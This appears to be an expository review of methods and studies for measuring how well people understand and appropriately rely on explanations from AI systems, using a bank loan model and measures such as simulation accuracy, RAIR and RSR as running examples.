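*Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes functional understanding, which lets people use a system and predict what it will do, from structural understanding, which is knowledge of how it works inside. For the loan model, a functional question might ask whether the model will approve an applicant who earns £38,000, owes £5,000 and has been in her job for six years. A structural question might ask whether an extra £1,000 of debt lowers every applicant's score by the same amount.

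Someone who believes that the model refuses everyone earning less than £35,000 could get many predictions right and still be unable to answer the question about debt. Conversely, an engineer may know that the model combines the votes of 100 decision trees but be unable to predict its decision about Anna.

Anna mostly needs functional understanding, since she wants to know what would happen if she applied again. An engineer repairing the model needs to know more about its structure. Most of the experiments below test prediction, which Mindlin and colleagues chose partly because it is easier to measure.

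Self-ratings don't separate understanding the model from knowing how to use the assistant. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to pair a phone with a speaker who asks, "How does this work?" They want instructions, not an explanation of radio waves. Similarly, if the bank asks Anna whether she understands how the loan model works, she may say yes because she knows how to use the assistant.

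### Four kinds of test question

| Test | Example | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Will the model approve this new applicant? | The model's output |
| Counterfactual simulation | The model refused Anna. What would it decide if she had half the debts? | The model's output for the changed application |
| Comprehension question | True or false: Anna's years in the job counted against her. | The explanation, once the evaluator has checked it against the model |
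| Feature ranking | Put Anna's four inputs in order of their effect on her score. | An explanation method such as SHAP |

In forward simulation, the test case must be one the assistant hasn't explained. Hase and Bansal (2020) point out in *Evaluating Explainable AI* that some explanations reveal the model's decision. LIME, for example, reports a predicted probability, so participants who see a LIME explanation of the test case can read the decision from it.

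Counterfactual simulation is closer to what Anna wants to do, because she already knows the decision on her application and wonders how changing the application would affect that decision.

Comprehension questions can test either memory or inference. *The Role of Lexical Alignment in Human Understanding of Explanations* describes an experiment in which a conversational agent explained a set of causes and effects. Participants then answered yes-or-no, fill-in-the-blank and "what" questions, and some of the yes-or-no questions required an inference. People remembered more when the agent had adopted their wording. Scoring inference separately is useful because Anna could remember that £45,000 would have been enough without realising that this figure assumes her debts stay the same.

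For feature ranking, the evaluator can compare the user's order with the model's by using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of features and d is the difference between a feature's two ranks. For Anna, SHAP ranks the features in the order income, debts, years in the job, credit history. Suppose she puts credit history first and keeps the other three in the same order. Credit history is then off by three places and the others by one place each, so Σd² is 12 and ρ is 1 − 72/60 = −0.2. ρ would be 1 for a perfect match and −1 for a complete reversal.

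Ranking is the weakest of the four tests. Its answer key comes from an explanation method, so if SHAP misrepresents the model, the evaluator will mark correct answers as mistakes. Ranks also leave out how far apart the SHAP values are. Swapping income and debts, whose values are −0.15 and −0.12, lowers Anna's score as much as swapping debts and years in the job, whose values are much further apart.

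### Why a good score may only show good intuition

Participants may be able to predict some of a loan model's decisions without any explanation, because most people know that a low income and high debts make it harder to get a loan. Participants who correctly predict 75% of the decisions after using the assistant might have predicted 70% without it. The evaluator therefore needs a baseline, either from testing the same people beforehand or from a control group that doesn't get the explanations.

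Tests also work better when participants can't answer the questions from general knowledge. *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) studied a model for university admissions. Nearly anyone would guess that better grades improve a student's chances, so a correct answer about grades shows little about whether a participant understands the model. The researchers therefore hid the names of some inputs and asked, for example, what would happen if "Unnamed Attribute 1" rose from 40 to 70. However, the unnamed inputs made some participants trust the model less.

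Hase and Bansal chose test cases so that participants could not score well on intuition alone. One of their models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 and was right about 83% of the time. On ordinary cases, participants who always guessed the correct income category would match the model's predictions 83% of the time without knowing anything about the model. The researchers used equal numbers of the model's correct and incorrect predictions for each outcome, so this strategy would score 50%. This makes the test fairer but less realistic, since the model is wrong in half the cases.

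They also tested people before and after showing them explanations. The forward test had four stages:

1. Participants studied 16 cases with the model's predictions but no explanations.
2. They predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new cases, without looking back.
3. They studied the original 16 cases again, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the output for the same new cases again.

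In the counterfactual test, participants saw each case with its true label, the model's prediction and an altered version of the case. They predicted the model's output for the altered version, then repeated the task with an explanation of the original prediction.

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates on the income model and a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, collecting 2,166 responses. They compared LIME, anchors, a method that shows step by step how to change the prediction, a method that compares each case with a typical one, and a combination of all four. Before seeing the explanations, participants correctly predicted 70.7% of the income model's outputs and 62.7% of the review model's.

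LIME raised accuracy on the income model by 11.3 percentage points (p = 0.014). No other combination of method and model clearly improved accuracy. When the researchers grouped the results by type of test instead, comparison with a typical case raised counterfactual accuracy by 9.5 points (p = 0.032). Two of the 20 comparisons were therefore significant, and chance alone would produce about one, so the evidence for either method is fairly weak.

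Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people who rated an explanation highly were more likely to answer the matching question correctly. For the income model, participants gave the combined explanations the second-highest rating, 5.10 out of 7, but their accuracy rose by only 0.3 points.

Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement between rounds to the explanations, but participants also studied the examples twice and answered the same questions twice. A control group that repeated both rounds without explanations would have shown how much of the improvement came from practice.

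Some participants also found it hard to remember what they had learned by the time of the forward test. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes a study that reduced this problem by alternating between training and testing.

### A three-phase test of interactive explanations

Mindlin and colleagues used a before-and-after design to compare interactive explanations with static ones. Their model also predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, from facts such as age, occupation and investment results. Participants went through three phases:

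1. **Initial test.** They predicted the model's output for a set of people, using only their own knowledge. This gave a score for intuition.
2. **Learning.** They guessed the model's output for a person, then saw the real output and could read explanations. Next they predicted the output for a slightly altered version of that person, with the changes highlighted. Repeating this gave a score for understanding during learning.
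3. **Final test.** They returned to the people from the initial test and predicted the model's output again, without explanations. This gave a score for final understanding.

The two groups differed only in the learning phase. The static group got a written report with every available explanation. The interactive group picked questions from a menu and saw the answers in a chat window. The menu covered the most and least important features, the strength of each feature, counterfactuals, anchors, what-if queries and the range of values in the data.

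Some people's outcomes are harder to predict than others', so Mindlin and colleagues scored the initial and final tests with a one-parameter item response model. In its standard form, the chance that a participant answers correctly is:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is the participant's ability and b is the difficulty of the case. If the two are equal, the chance is 50%. A participant with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on a case of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on a case of difficulty 2.

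The evaluator scores a participant by finding the ability, θ, that best fits their answers. If someone gets two out of three cases right, and the difficulties are −1, 0 and 1, the best estimate is the ability at which we would expect two correct answers. At θ = 0.8, the chances of answering each case correctly are 0.86, 0.69 and 0.45, which add up to 2. If the difficulties were 0, 1 and 2, two correct answers would give an estimate of 1.8.

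The model gives the same score whichever two answers were correct, so if everyone answers the same cases, it ranks people in the same order as a simple count of correct answers. The adjustment matters when participants answer different cases. Mindlin and colleagues estimated the difficulties separately for the two tests, so the scores are better for comparing groups on one test than for measuring a person's progress from one test to the other.

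They recruited 200 people through Prolific and analysed data from 107, with 53 in the interactive group and 54 in the static group. The groups didn't differ significantly in intuition, but the interactive group did significantly better on the final test (p = 0.004). The reported statistics imply that a randomly chosen member of the interactive group would outscore one from the static group about 65% of the time, if we split ties evenly. The p-value appears to come from a one-sided test, but a two-sided test would give about 0.008, which is still significant.

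The groups didn't differ significantly in how well they felt they understood the model or in how confident they were in their final predictions. If Mindlin and colleagues had used only a questionnaire, they would have concluded that interaction made no difference.

The groups also did about equally well on the altered cases during the learning phase. The advantage appeared only later, when the explanations were no longer available. Mindlin and colleagues suggest that choosing questions makes people think harder, which would fit this pattern, but they didn't test that idea separately.

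The study's main weakness is the number of participants the researchers excluded. Most of the filters were ordinary, such as removing people who rushed or didn't finish. But the researchers had also added an irrelevant input called "Work Life Balance", which the explanations always listed as least important, and they removed participants who used it to justify their final answers. Some of these people may have been paying attention but misunderstood the explanations, and the study was meant to measure such misunderstandings. If one format caused more of them than the other, removing these participants would have distorted the comparison. Analyzing everyone who finished would show whether the exclusions affected the result.

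Mindlin and colleagues also compared the 15 members of the interactive group who improved most with 15 who didn't improve. Those who improved most asked significantly more what-if questions and somewhat more about the range of each feature. They usually began with the most important features and then explored individual ones, while those who didn't improve more often went straight to what-if questions. Yet both groups rated the what-if answers as the least useful. The bank shouldn't remove a what-if tool just because applicants rate it poorly. However, the comparison doesn't prove that the tool caused the improvement, since keen participants may have asked more questions.

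The experiment supports letting people choose from a menu, but not necessarily free conversation. It also used mostly categorical inputs, such as occupation, because 80 computer science students in a pilot had struggled to memorise the numerical thresholds of a diabetes model. Anna's model depends on amounts of money, so applicants may remember less about it than the experiment's participants did about the income model.

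### How other interactive systems compare

Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned 199 people to one of five ways of learning about the admissions model. The control group saw only a list of the inputs. The other four groups used interfaces that were either static or interactive, and that either showed or hid how the model weighted and added up the inputs. The interactive interfaces let users change a student's profile and see the resulting decision. The static interface that hid the calculation showed 20 fixed student profiles. Everyone then answered 12 questions.

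| Interface | Correct answers out of 12 | Perceived understanding (1 to 7) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of inputs only | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Static, calculation hidden | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| Static, calculation shown | 6.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Interactive, calculation hidden | 6.9 | 5.3 | 10.0 |
| Interactive, calculation shown | 7.5 | 5.4 | 11.9 |

With interaction, people answered about two more questions correctly but spent nearly five minutes longer on the task. Some of the gain may come from the extra time, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of interaction. When people were shown the calculation, they answered about one more question correctly, but how well they thought they understood the model didn't change significantly. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is because seeing the calculation also made people aware of its complexity.

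Mindlin and colleagues object that this study didn't measure participants' intuition first, so it can't firmly attribute the improvement to the explanations. That seems too strict, because random assignment should make the groups' intuitions similar on average, and the control group shows how well people do with little more than intuition. An initial test would still make the comparisons more precise and show which individuals improved.

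In this study, interaction raised both perceived and tested understanding, whereas Mindlin and colleagues found a difference only in tested understanding. The different interfaces may be the reason, since changing a profile and seeing the decision change probably feels more like mastering the model than picking questions from a menu does.

*May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* tested whether free conversation helps users understand explanations. No suitable chatbot existed yet, so human experts posed as one. The 120 participants saw five images that three image classifiers had labelled identically, and used a different explanation for each classifier to pick the most accurate one. Half then discussed another example with the "chatbot", while the other half spent 15 minutes reading about it. Everyone then repeated the test. Some participants saw explanations from LIME, and others from Grad-CAM,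 which produces a heatmap of the parts of an image that influenced the classifier.

| Explanation and activity | Correct choices: before | Correct choices: after | Perceived understanding (1 to 7): before | Perceived understanding: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, conversation | 38% | 53% | 4.03 | 5.30 |
| LIME, reading | 37% | 40% | 4.57 | 4.60 |
| Grad-CAM, conversation | 82% | 92% | 4.17 | 5.43 |
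| Grad-CAM, reading | 81% | 79% | 4.07 | 4.40 |

Conversation helped with both methods, while reading for the same length of time didn't, so the extra time can't explain the improvement. After the conversation, people who had discussed LIME felt almost as knowledgeable as those who had discussed Grad-CAM, but they got only 53% of the choices right, compared with 92% for the Grad-CAM group. Random guessing would have got 33% right.

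The experts could also explain things that weren't on the page, such as what a deep learning model is, while the control group had no access to this information. The result shows that an expert's answers are valuable, but a well-written guide to common questions might have provided some of the same benefit.

*Conversational Explanations* reports a similar experiment with 60 participants and a real chatbot called EMCEE. Averaged over four explanation methods, correct choices rose from 46% to 67% with EMCEE, from 46% to 54% with the language model EMCEE was based on, and from 45% to 47% with reading alone. The groups' improvements differed significantly (p = 0.007). With three groups and four methods, each combination had only about five people, so the experiment can't reliably show which methods EMCEE explains best.

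Asking people to choose between classifiers tests whether they can read an explanation and judge which classifier's output is better justified, but not whether they can predict what a classifier would do. The researchers also chose images for which the better classifier had the more sensible explanation, so the test rewards choosing the classifier that has one. In real use, an accurate model can have a strange explanation, and choosing this way could then lead people to the wrong model.

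In *Towards a Deeper Understanding* (2025), Feustel, Schindler and colleagues studied 80 people who each had two conversations with a chatbot about loan and diabetes predictions. In one conversation, the chatbot could add arguments about the subject, such as why lenders like to see income paid directly into an applicant's account. The researchers asked participants whether they agreed with the model's decisions and found them plausible, but didn't test their understanding.

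For some participants, the researchers trained the model on reversed labels so that its decisions were systematically wrong. Among people who discussed this version of the loan model, those who asked for arguments agreed with it more (4.15 out of 5) than those who didn't (3.30). The difference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.03), but participants chose whether to ask, so the arguments may not have caused it.

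Even so, the result shows why measuring agreement is a poor substitute for testing understanding. The arguments were about lending in general, so someone could learn a lot from them without learning that this model's decisions were reversed. A simulation task would have exposed the problem, because anyone who understood the model would have predicted that it would refuse good applicants. Reversed models could also be useful in other tests of understanding, since participants who rely on intuition will get most answers wrong.

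### Testing with the assistant open or closed

If Anna can use the assistant during the test, she can answer a question about £45,000 by typing it in, so a correct answer shows that she can find and recognise information. If the evaluator closes the assistant first, a correct answer shows that she has learned something about the model or guessed well. Nguyen and colleagues tested people with SimXAI open, while researchers who studied a bike-rental model closed the assistant first.

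The two kinds of test can give very different results. Suppose applicants correctly predict 60% of the loan model's decisions before using the assistant, 90% with it open and 62% after it closes. The assistant helps them while they use it, but they retain little about the model afterwards. That may be enough for Anna, since she can open it again whenever she plans a change. It is less suitable for training loan officers to notice strange decisions, because they have to suspect a problem before they think to ask about it.

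In Hase and Bansal's study, participants could see the explanations during the counterfactual test but not during the forward test. Explanations that compared a case with a typical one helped only in the counterfactual test, and the researchers suggest that such explanations may work only when people can see them next to the case. The two tests also contained different questions, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of seeing explanations during a test.

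Cheng and colleagues' results are harder to classify because they describe the procedure in two ways. They say participants explored the interface and then completed a survey, but also that participants spent the time "using the explanation interfaces to answer quiz questions". If the interactive interface was still open, people could have answered some questions by trying out the changes, and part of its two-point advantage would come from looking up answers.

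An evaluator can give both tests to the same participants, using different cases of similar difficulty. In the open test, it makes sense to disable any function that simply returns the model's prediction for the test case, because otherwise the test mostly measures whether participants can copy an application into the assistant.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often overestimate how well they understand how things work, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the original experiments by Rozenblit and Keil, who asked people to rate their understanding of 48 things, such as zips and can openers. Participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain.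 The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

An explanation of an AI model could easily produce the same illusion. Anna sees that her income counted for −0.15 and her debts for −0.12, and she may therefore feel that she knows how the model decides. But these numbers describe only her own case and don't show how income and debts interact in other cases.

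Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested users' understanding of a model that estimated the risk that a borrower would miss a payment. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, with each input shaded according to its SHAP value. They could load more requests and try out hypothetical ones. The researchers supervised 40 participants by video call, and another 107 took part online without supervision.

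After exploring the table, participants wrote an explanation of the model and then answered eight questions. In six, they chose which of five ranges contained the model's risk estimate for a borrower. In the other two, they picked which of three borrowers had the highest or lowest risk. They then saw their results. At each stage, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7.

| Stage | Supervised | Online |
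|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | Not included | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the test questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The supervised group answered an average of 2.85 questions correctly and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 for random guessing. By the end, 63% of the supervised group and 72% of the online group gave lower ratings than they had after exploring the explanations.

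Writing an explanation lowered the supervised group's self-ratings but had little effect on those of the online group, who spent much less time on it. Answering the test questions didn't significantly lower either group's ratings until people saw how many answers they had got wrong. An evaluator who asks for a self-rating after a test but before giving the results may therefore still get an inflated one.

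The experiment is good evidence that people overestimated their understanding, but weaker evidence that the explanations caused this. The online group already rated their understanding 4.33 before seeing any explanations, and the explanations raised that rating by only 0.42. Chromik and colleagues also tested only people who had seen explanations, so participants may have beaten random guessing because of what they learned from the table or the sensible ideas they already had about who repays loans.

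Chat may strengthen the illusion of understanding. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* argues that people may believe they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI, and that the illusion will grow as access becomes easier. *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, a conference poster (Aslanov, 2025), reports that using ChatGPT to find explanations magnifies the illusion. This research concerns explanations in general, so it is only indirect evidence about chatbots that explain a particular model.

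Testing can also help correct the illusion. In Chromik and colleagues' study, 85% of the supervised group and 69% of the online group agreed that the procedure had helped them judge their own understanding. The bank could build a short version into its assistant, which would ask Anna to predict what would happen if she paid off half her debts. It would then need to show her the model's answer next to her own, since the online participants' confidence fell only once they saw their test results.

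## Do interactive explanations lead to better decisions?

A loan officer may be able to predict what the bank's model will decide and still follow it when it is wrong, so the bank also has to measure the decisions officers make with the assistant. It should compare these with the decisions that officers and the model each make alone. Suppose officers get 60% of decisions right alone, and 65% with a model that is right 70% of the time. The model has helped the officers, but the bank would have made fewer mistakes by leaving every decision to the model.

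A person and an AI achieve complementary performance when they do better together than either does alone. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, point out that this seldom happens in hard prediction tasks, such as judging who will reoffend. People usually do better with an AI than alone, but the AI alone does better still. For the pair to outperform the AI, an explanation has to help people see which outputs to reject. If it only makes them accept more outputs, right or wrong, they can at best match the AI.

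### Measuring reliance on ten loans

Suppose an officer reviews ten past loans whose outcomes the bank knows. She first decides alone, then sees the model's recommendation with an explanation, and makes a final decision. The model is right on 7 loans and her first decision is right on 6, split as follows:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Officer right at first | 4 | 2 |
| Officer wrong at first | 3 | 1 |

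She and the model disagree on five loans, and the result depends on what she does with those. Researchers commonly use four measures, for which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas:

- **Agreement** is the share of all final decisions that match the AI's.
- **Switching** is the share of initial disagreements in which the user adopts the AI's decision.
- **Relative positive AI reliance (RAIR)** is the share of cases with a wrong user and a right AI in which the user switches.
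- **Relative positive self-reliance (RSR)** is the share of cases with a right user and a wrong AI in which the user holds firm.

The officer could respond to the model in several ways:

| Officer's behaviour | Correct | Agreement | Switching | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes her mind | 6 | 50% | 0% | 0 | 1 |
| Always follows the model | 7 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| Switches on 2 of the 3 loans where she should, and 1 of the 2 where she shouldn't | 7 | 80% | 60% | 0.67 | 0.5 |
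| Switches only when she should | 9 | 80% | 60% | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a loan officer judges 6 of 10 loans correctly on her own, and the model judges 7 correctly. Accuracy alone doesn't show how well she uses the model, because she can raise her score to 7 by always following it. An officer who catches one of the model's mistakes can get the same score as an officer who catches none. How often officers agree with the model or switch to its answer can also be identical for one who gets 9 loans right and one who gets 7. No officer gets all 10 right, because she and the model make the same mistake on one loan, which leaves her no reason to reconsider.

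If she never abandons a decision that the model shares, she gets 4 + 3 × RAIR + 2 × RSR decisions right, and she needs more than 7 to beat the model. A RAIR of 0.8 and an RSR of 0.4, averaged over many such sets of loans, would give 7.2. According to *Explain To Decide* (2023), Schemmer and colleagues count any pair of values that produces complementary performance as appropriate reliance. By that standard, the same pair can be appropriate on one set of loans but not on another. If the officer had been right only where the model was right, no pair of values would let her beat it.

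Evaluators need both ratios because an explanation can improve one and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to a higher RAIR than feature-based explanations, but a lower RSR than no explanation at all. Averaging the two ratios could have hidden both effects.

In practice, RSR often rests on very few cases. In the example it depends on two loans, so an officer can score only 0, 0.5 or 1. RSR is undefined for an officer whose first decision is wrong on all of the model's mistakes, and researchers have to say how they treat such officers. The ratios also require a first decision without the AI, so officers who normally see the recommendation straight away may rely on it more than they do in the test.

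Trust ratings only roughly predict how much people rely on an AI. Barbu and colleagues cite a study of 223 dermatologists in which self-reported trust accounted for at most 24% of the variation in reliance.

### An experiment with 306 people

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) describes an experiment very similar to the example. The 306 participants each judged ten loan applications, each with 11 inputs such as income and credit history. For each one, they decided alone, saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. In a pilot, 20 people without the AI were right about 60% of the time, so the researchers chose loans on which the AI was right 70% of the time.

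One group got the recommendation without any explanation. Another could also open a dashboard with five explanation methods, including SHAP, counterfactuals and what-if queries. Two groups got the same methods through a chat with a menu of questions, and one of these chats also prompted participants to check the factors behind their first decision. The last group had a free-text chat run by GPT-4.

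| Measure | No explanation | Dashboard | Menu chat | Menu chat with prompts | Language-model chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Agreement | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Switching | 31% | 57% | 58% | 57% | 57% |
| RAIR | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| RSR | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Average time (minutes) | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between groups (p = 0.059), and every group was less accurate than the AI alone. People with the language-model chat took nearly three times as long as those with no explanation and judged about the same number of loans correctly.

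Accuracy hardly changed because the explanations led people to follow more of the right recommendations but also more of the wrong ones, and these effects nearly cancelled out. Since there were only two possible decisions, the number of right and wrong recommendations people followed can be calculated from accuracy and agreement. The group without explanations followed about 5.3 of the 7 right recommendations and overruled 0.9 of the 3 wrong ones. The language-model group followed 6.1 of the right ones but overruled only 0.2 of the wrong ones, or about one in 15.

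The evidence is stronger for the harm than for the benefit. RSR was significantly lower in all four groups with explanations than in the group without them. RAIR was significantly higher only with the plain menu chat, and the overall test for RAIR (p = 0.026) did not meet the stricter threshold of 0.0125 that the researchers used because they tested several hypotheses.

The lowest RSR, 0.11, should also be read with some caution. He and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses and plans before collecting data, but they added the language-model chat that produced this result as a follow-up. They recruited its 61 users separately, so those users may have differed from the others in ways that random assignment would have evened out. The broader finding of overreliance doesn't depend on this group, because RSR also fell to between 0.23 and 0.29 with the dashboard and menu chats.

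The researchers suspect that the explanations created an illusion of explanatory depth, but they didn't test this directly. Users of the language-model chat may also have mistaken the assistant's answers for a second opinion. The chat logs contain 1,946 user messages, about three per loan, and some users asked the assistant whether it thought the applicant was creditworthy. If the assistant answers from the model's own output, it can only repeat the model's recommendation. Weak incentives may also have contributed, since participants earned a bonus of only £0.05 for each correct decision, or £0.50 for a perfect score.

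### How the result changed in the retelling

In their abstract, He and colleagues write that the conversational interface can help users understand the AI better than the dashboard does. Their test of that hypothesis found no significant difference between the dashboard and the two menu chats, and they report that the hypothesis was not supported. On their one objective measure of understanding, the language-model group did significantly worse than the other three groups with explanations.

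Later papers have repeated a favourable version of the experiment's findings. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment as evidence that conversational explanations lead to higher objective understanding. It also cites the experiment as evidence that conversation helps people find information faster, although the experiment's chat users spent longer on the study than its dashboard users. It does repeat the warning about overreliance. A bank that read only such summaries could easily conclude that chat users had understood more and worked faster than dashboard users.

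The objective measure of understanding also has a problem, because He et al. asked participants which three factors had most influenced their own decision and compared the answers with the SHAP ranking. Someone who adopted the model's reasons along with its recommendation would score well, while an officer who knew exactly what the model relied on, but thought it was relying on the wrong things, would score badly. This may explain why people who scored higher on this measure were more accurate overall (a correlation of 0.33) but less likely to hold firm when the AI was wrong (−0.30 with RSR). Perceived understanding of the factors had almost the same correlation with RSR (−0.29) and practically none with accuracy (0.05).

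One apparent replication should not be counted as independent evidence. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 57 people checked 20 alerts about possible attacks on drones. It also reports that RSR fell from 0.57 without explanations to 0.29 with a dashboard and 0.11 with a language-model chat. Its averages, standard deviations and test statistics for agreement, switching, RAIR and RSR are all identical to those in the loan experiment. Two separate experiments with different people and tasks would almost never produce such a match.

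### Beating a deliberately weakened model

Kruschel and colleagues studied whether explanations help people correct a deliberately flawed model. The task was to predict how many bikes people would rent in a given hour. The researchers trained the model on only part of the data, which raised its average error from about 80 bikes to about 130. They also introduced some implausible patterns, such as predicting more rentals in high winds.

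All 42 participants saw the model's predictions and charts of how each input contributed to them. Some could ask a language-model assistant about the charts, while the others had a fixed set of questions and answers. After each of 16 practice cases, participants got feedback on their own and the model's accuracy. The researchers chose eight of these cases because the model did badly on them. Participants then predicted outcomes for new, similar cases without feedback or assistance, and answered questions about how the model worked and where it went wrong.

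| Measure | Chat | Fixed questions and answers | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in bikes | 100.73 | 97.87 | 120.56 (model alone) |
| Correct answers about how the model works | 50% | 47% | 20% (guessing) |
| Correct answers about where it goes wrong | 34% | 31% | 17% (guessing) |

Participants had an average error of 99.31 bikes, about 18% less than the model's on the same cases. None of the differences between the chat and the fixed answers was significant. Kruschel and colleagues doubt that a much larger sample would change this, but their figures don't rule out a difference large enough to matter. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in error runs from roughly 10 bikes in favour of the chat to 15 in favour of the fixed answers, and even 10 would matter because participants beat the model by only 21.

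It is harder to say why people beat the model, because every participant saw the explanations. They may have learned from the feedback, which repeatedly showed the model failing. They may have known without any chart that few people cycle in a storm. Or they may have averaged the model's prediction and their own guess. Suppose the true figure is 300, the model predicts 420 and a participant would have guessed 220. The average is 320, which is much closer than either, and the participant can choose it without understanding the model. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) notes that such gains are well documented when researchers combine independent human and AI judgments statistically.

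The experiment also had no group that worked without the model. If people alone would have had an average error of 90, working with the model made them worse. The result shows that people can beat a weak model after practising with it, but not that they achieved complementary performance or that explanations helped. Kruschel and colleagues call these results preliminary and plan a full study that will vary the charts, the assistance and the feedback separately and include a group with no assistance.

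### Visual puzzles and logic questions

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, compared showing people explanations with showing them only the AI's answer. The explanations were static, so the experiments didn't test chat, but the results show how much the effect of an explanation can depend on the task.

In the first experiment, 27 people worked on visual puzzles, choosing the missing panel of a pattern. They got 37.0% right on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 when they saw the explanation.

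In the second experiment, 100 people in five groups worked on harder puzzles. Four groups had help from an AI that was right on 60% of the puzzles, and these groups got between 53.5% and 60.5% right. The group without the AI got 24.6% right. Adding a written explanation, a heatmap or the AI's probability for each option made no significant difference.

Another 80 people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was again right on 60% of them. The last column of the table gives the recovery rate, the share of the AI's wrong answers that people replaced with the correct one. Recovery doesn't require a first decision, so it is easier to measure than RSR. It is also stricter, because it includes cases that people would have got wrong anyway. The perfect officer in the ten-loan example has an RSR of 1 but recovers only two of the model's three errors.

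| What people saw | Accuracy | Followed the AI when it was right | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| With language-model explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| With expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| With probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

The language-model explanations helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones, as He and colleagues had hoped to see with loans. People scored 72.5% with these explanations, above the AI's own 60%. No group worked without the AI, so this doesn't strictly prove complementary performance, but people who did so badly with the AI's answer probably wouldn't have reached 72.5% without the AI.

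The prompt used to generate the explanations may be part of the reason. It instructed ChatGPT-5 to describe every answer option and relate it to the question, not only to defend the option it chose. If participants saw all of this, they could have used it to argue against the AI. A loan assistant could similarly give the best arguments for both approval and refusal.

In an earlier version of the paper, Cohen and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from these experiments. They described a "persuasion paradox", in which fluent explanations make people more confident in an AI and more reliant on it without improving their decisions, and sometimes make those decisions worse. Part of their evidence was that, on the visual puzzles, people recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors with written explanations, compared with 37.5% with probabilities. In the November 2026 revision, they drop the phrase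 and state that this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.055).

The revision is more convincing, partly because of the p-value. Its appendix also shows that the written explanations and the probabilities came from different AI systems, and that the researchers chose puzzles separately for each group to keep the AI's accuracy at 60%. The people who saw written explanations may just have faced errors that were harder to spot.

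The earlier version also presented selective automation as the best performer on the puzzles, with 69.5% correct. This policy accepts the AI's answer when the AI's top two probabilities differ by more than 10 percentage points, and otherwise keeps the person's answer. The revision treats the figure as a benchmark, because nobody used the policy and the researchers calculated its score from the answers of people who had seen the probabilities. The benchmark is still useful for a bank, because a simple rule about when to involve an officer might help more than any explanation.

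### Why the results differ

Reviews don't settle whether interactive explanations lead to better decisions. Bertrand and colleagues reviewed 48 studies and found that interactive explanations improved perceived usefulness and the performance of people working with an AI, but took longer. Better performance doesn't imply complementary performance, because the team may still do worse than the AI alone, as all of He and colleagues' groups did. The reviewed studies also gave conflicting results on mental effort and overconfidence. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag describes the wider research on explanations as inconsistent too, with some studies reporting better decisions and others reporting no effect or harm.

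Much of the apparent conflict comes from the comparisons that researchers chose:

| Experiment | AI alone | People alone | Group with AI but no explanation? | Chat against a fixed or menu-free alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, loans | 70% correct | About 60% (pilot) | Yes | No significant difference in accuracy |
| Kruschel and colleagues, bikes | Error of 120.56 | Not measured | No | No significant difference in error |
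| Cohen and colleagues, puzzles | 60% correct | 24.6% correct | Yes | Not tested |
| Cohen and colleagues, logic | 60% correct | Not measured | Yes | Not tested |

Neither the loan experiment nor the bike experiment found a difference in decision quality between chat and another way of presenting the same explanations. The two seem to disagree because participants beat the model in only one of them. But whether people beat the model depends on how good it is, and Kruschel and colleagues made theirs worse on purpose.

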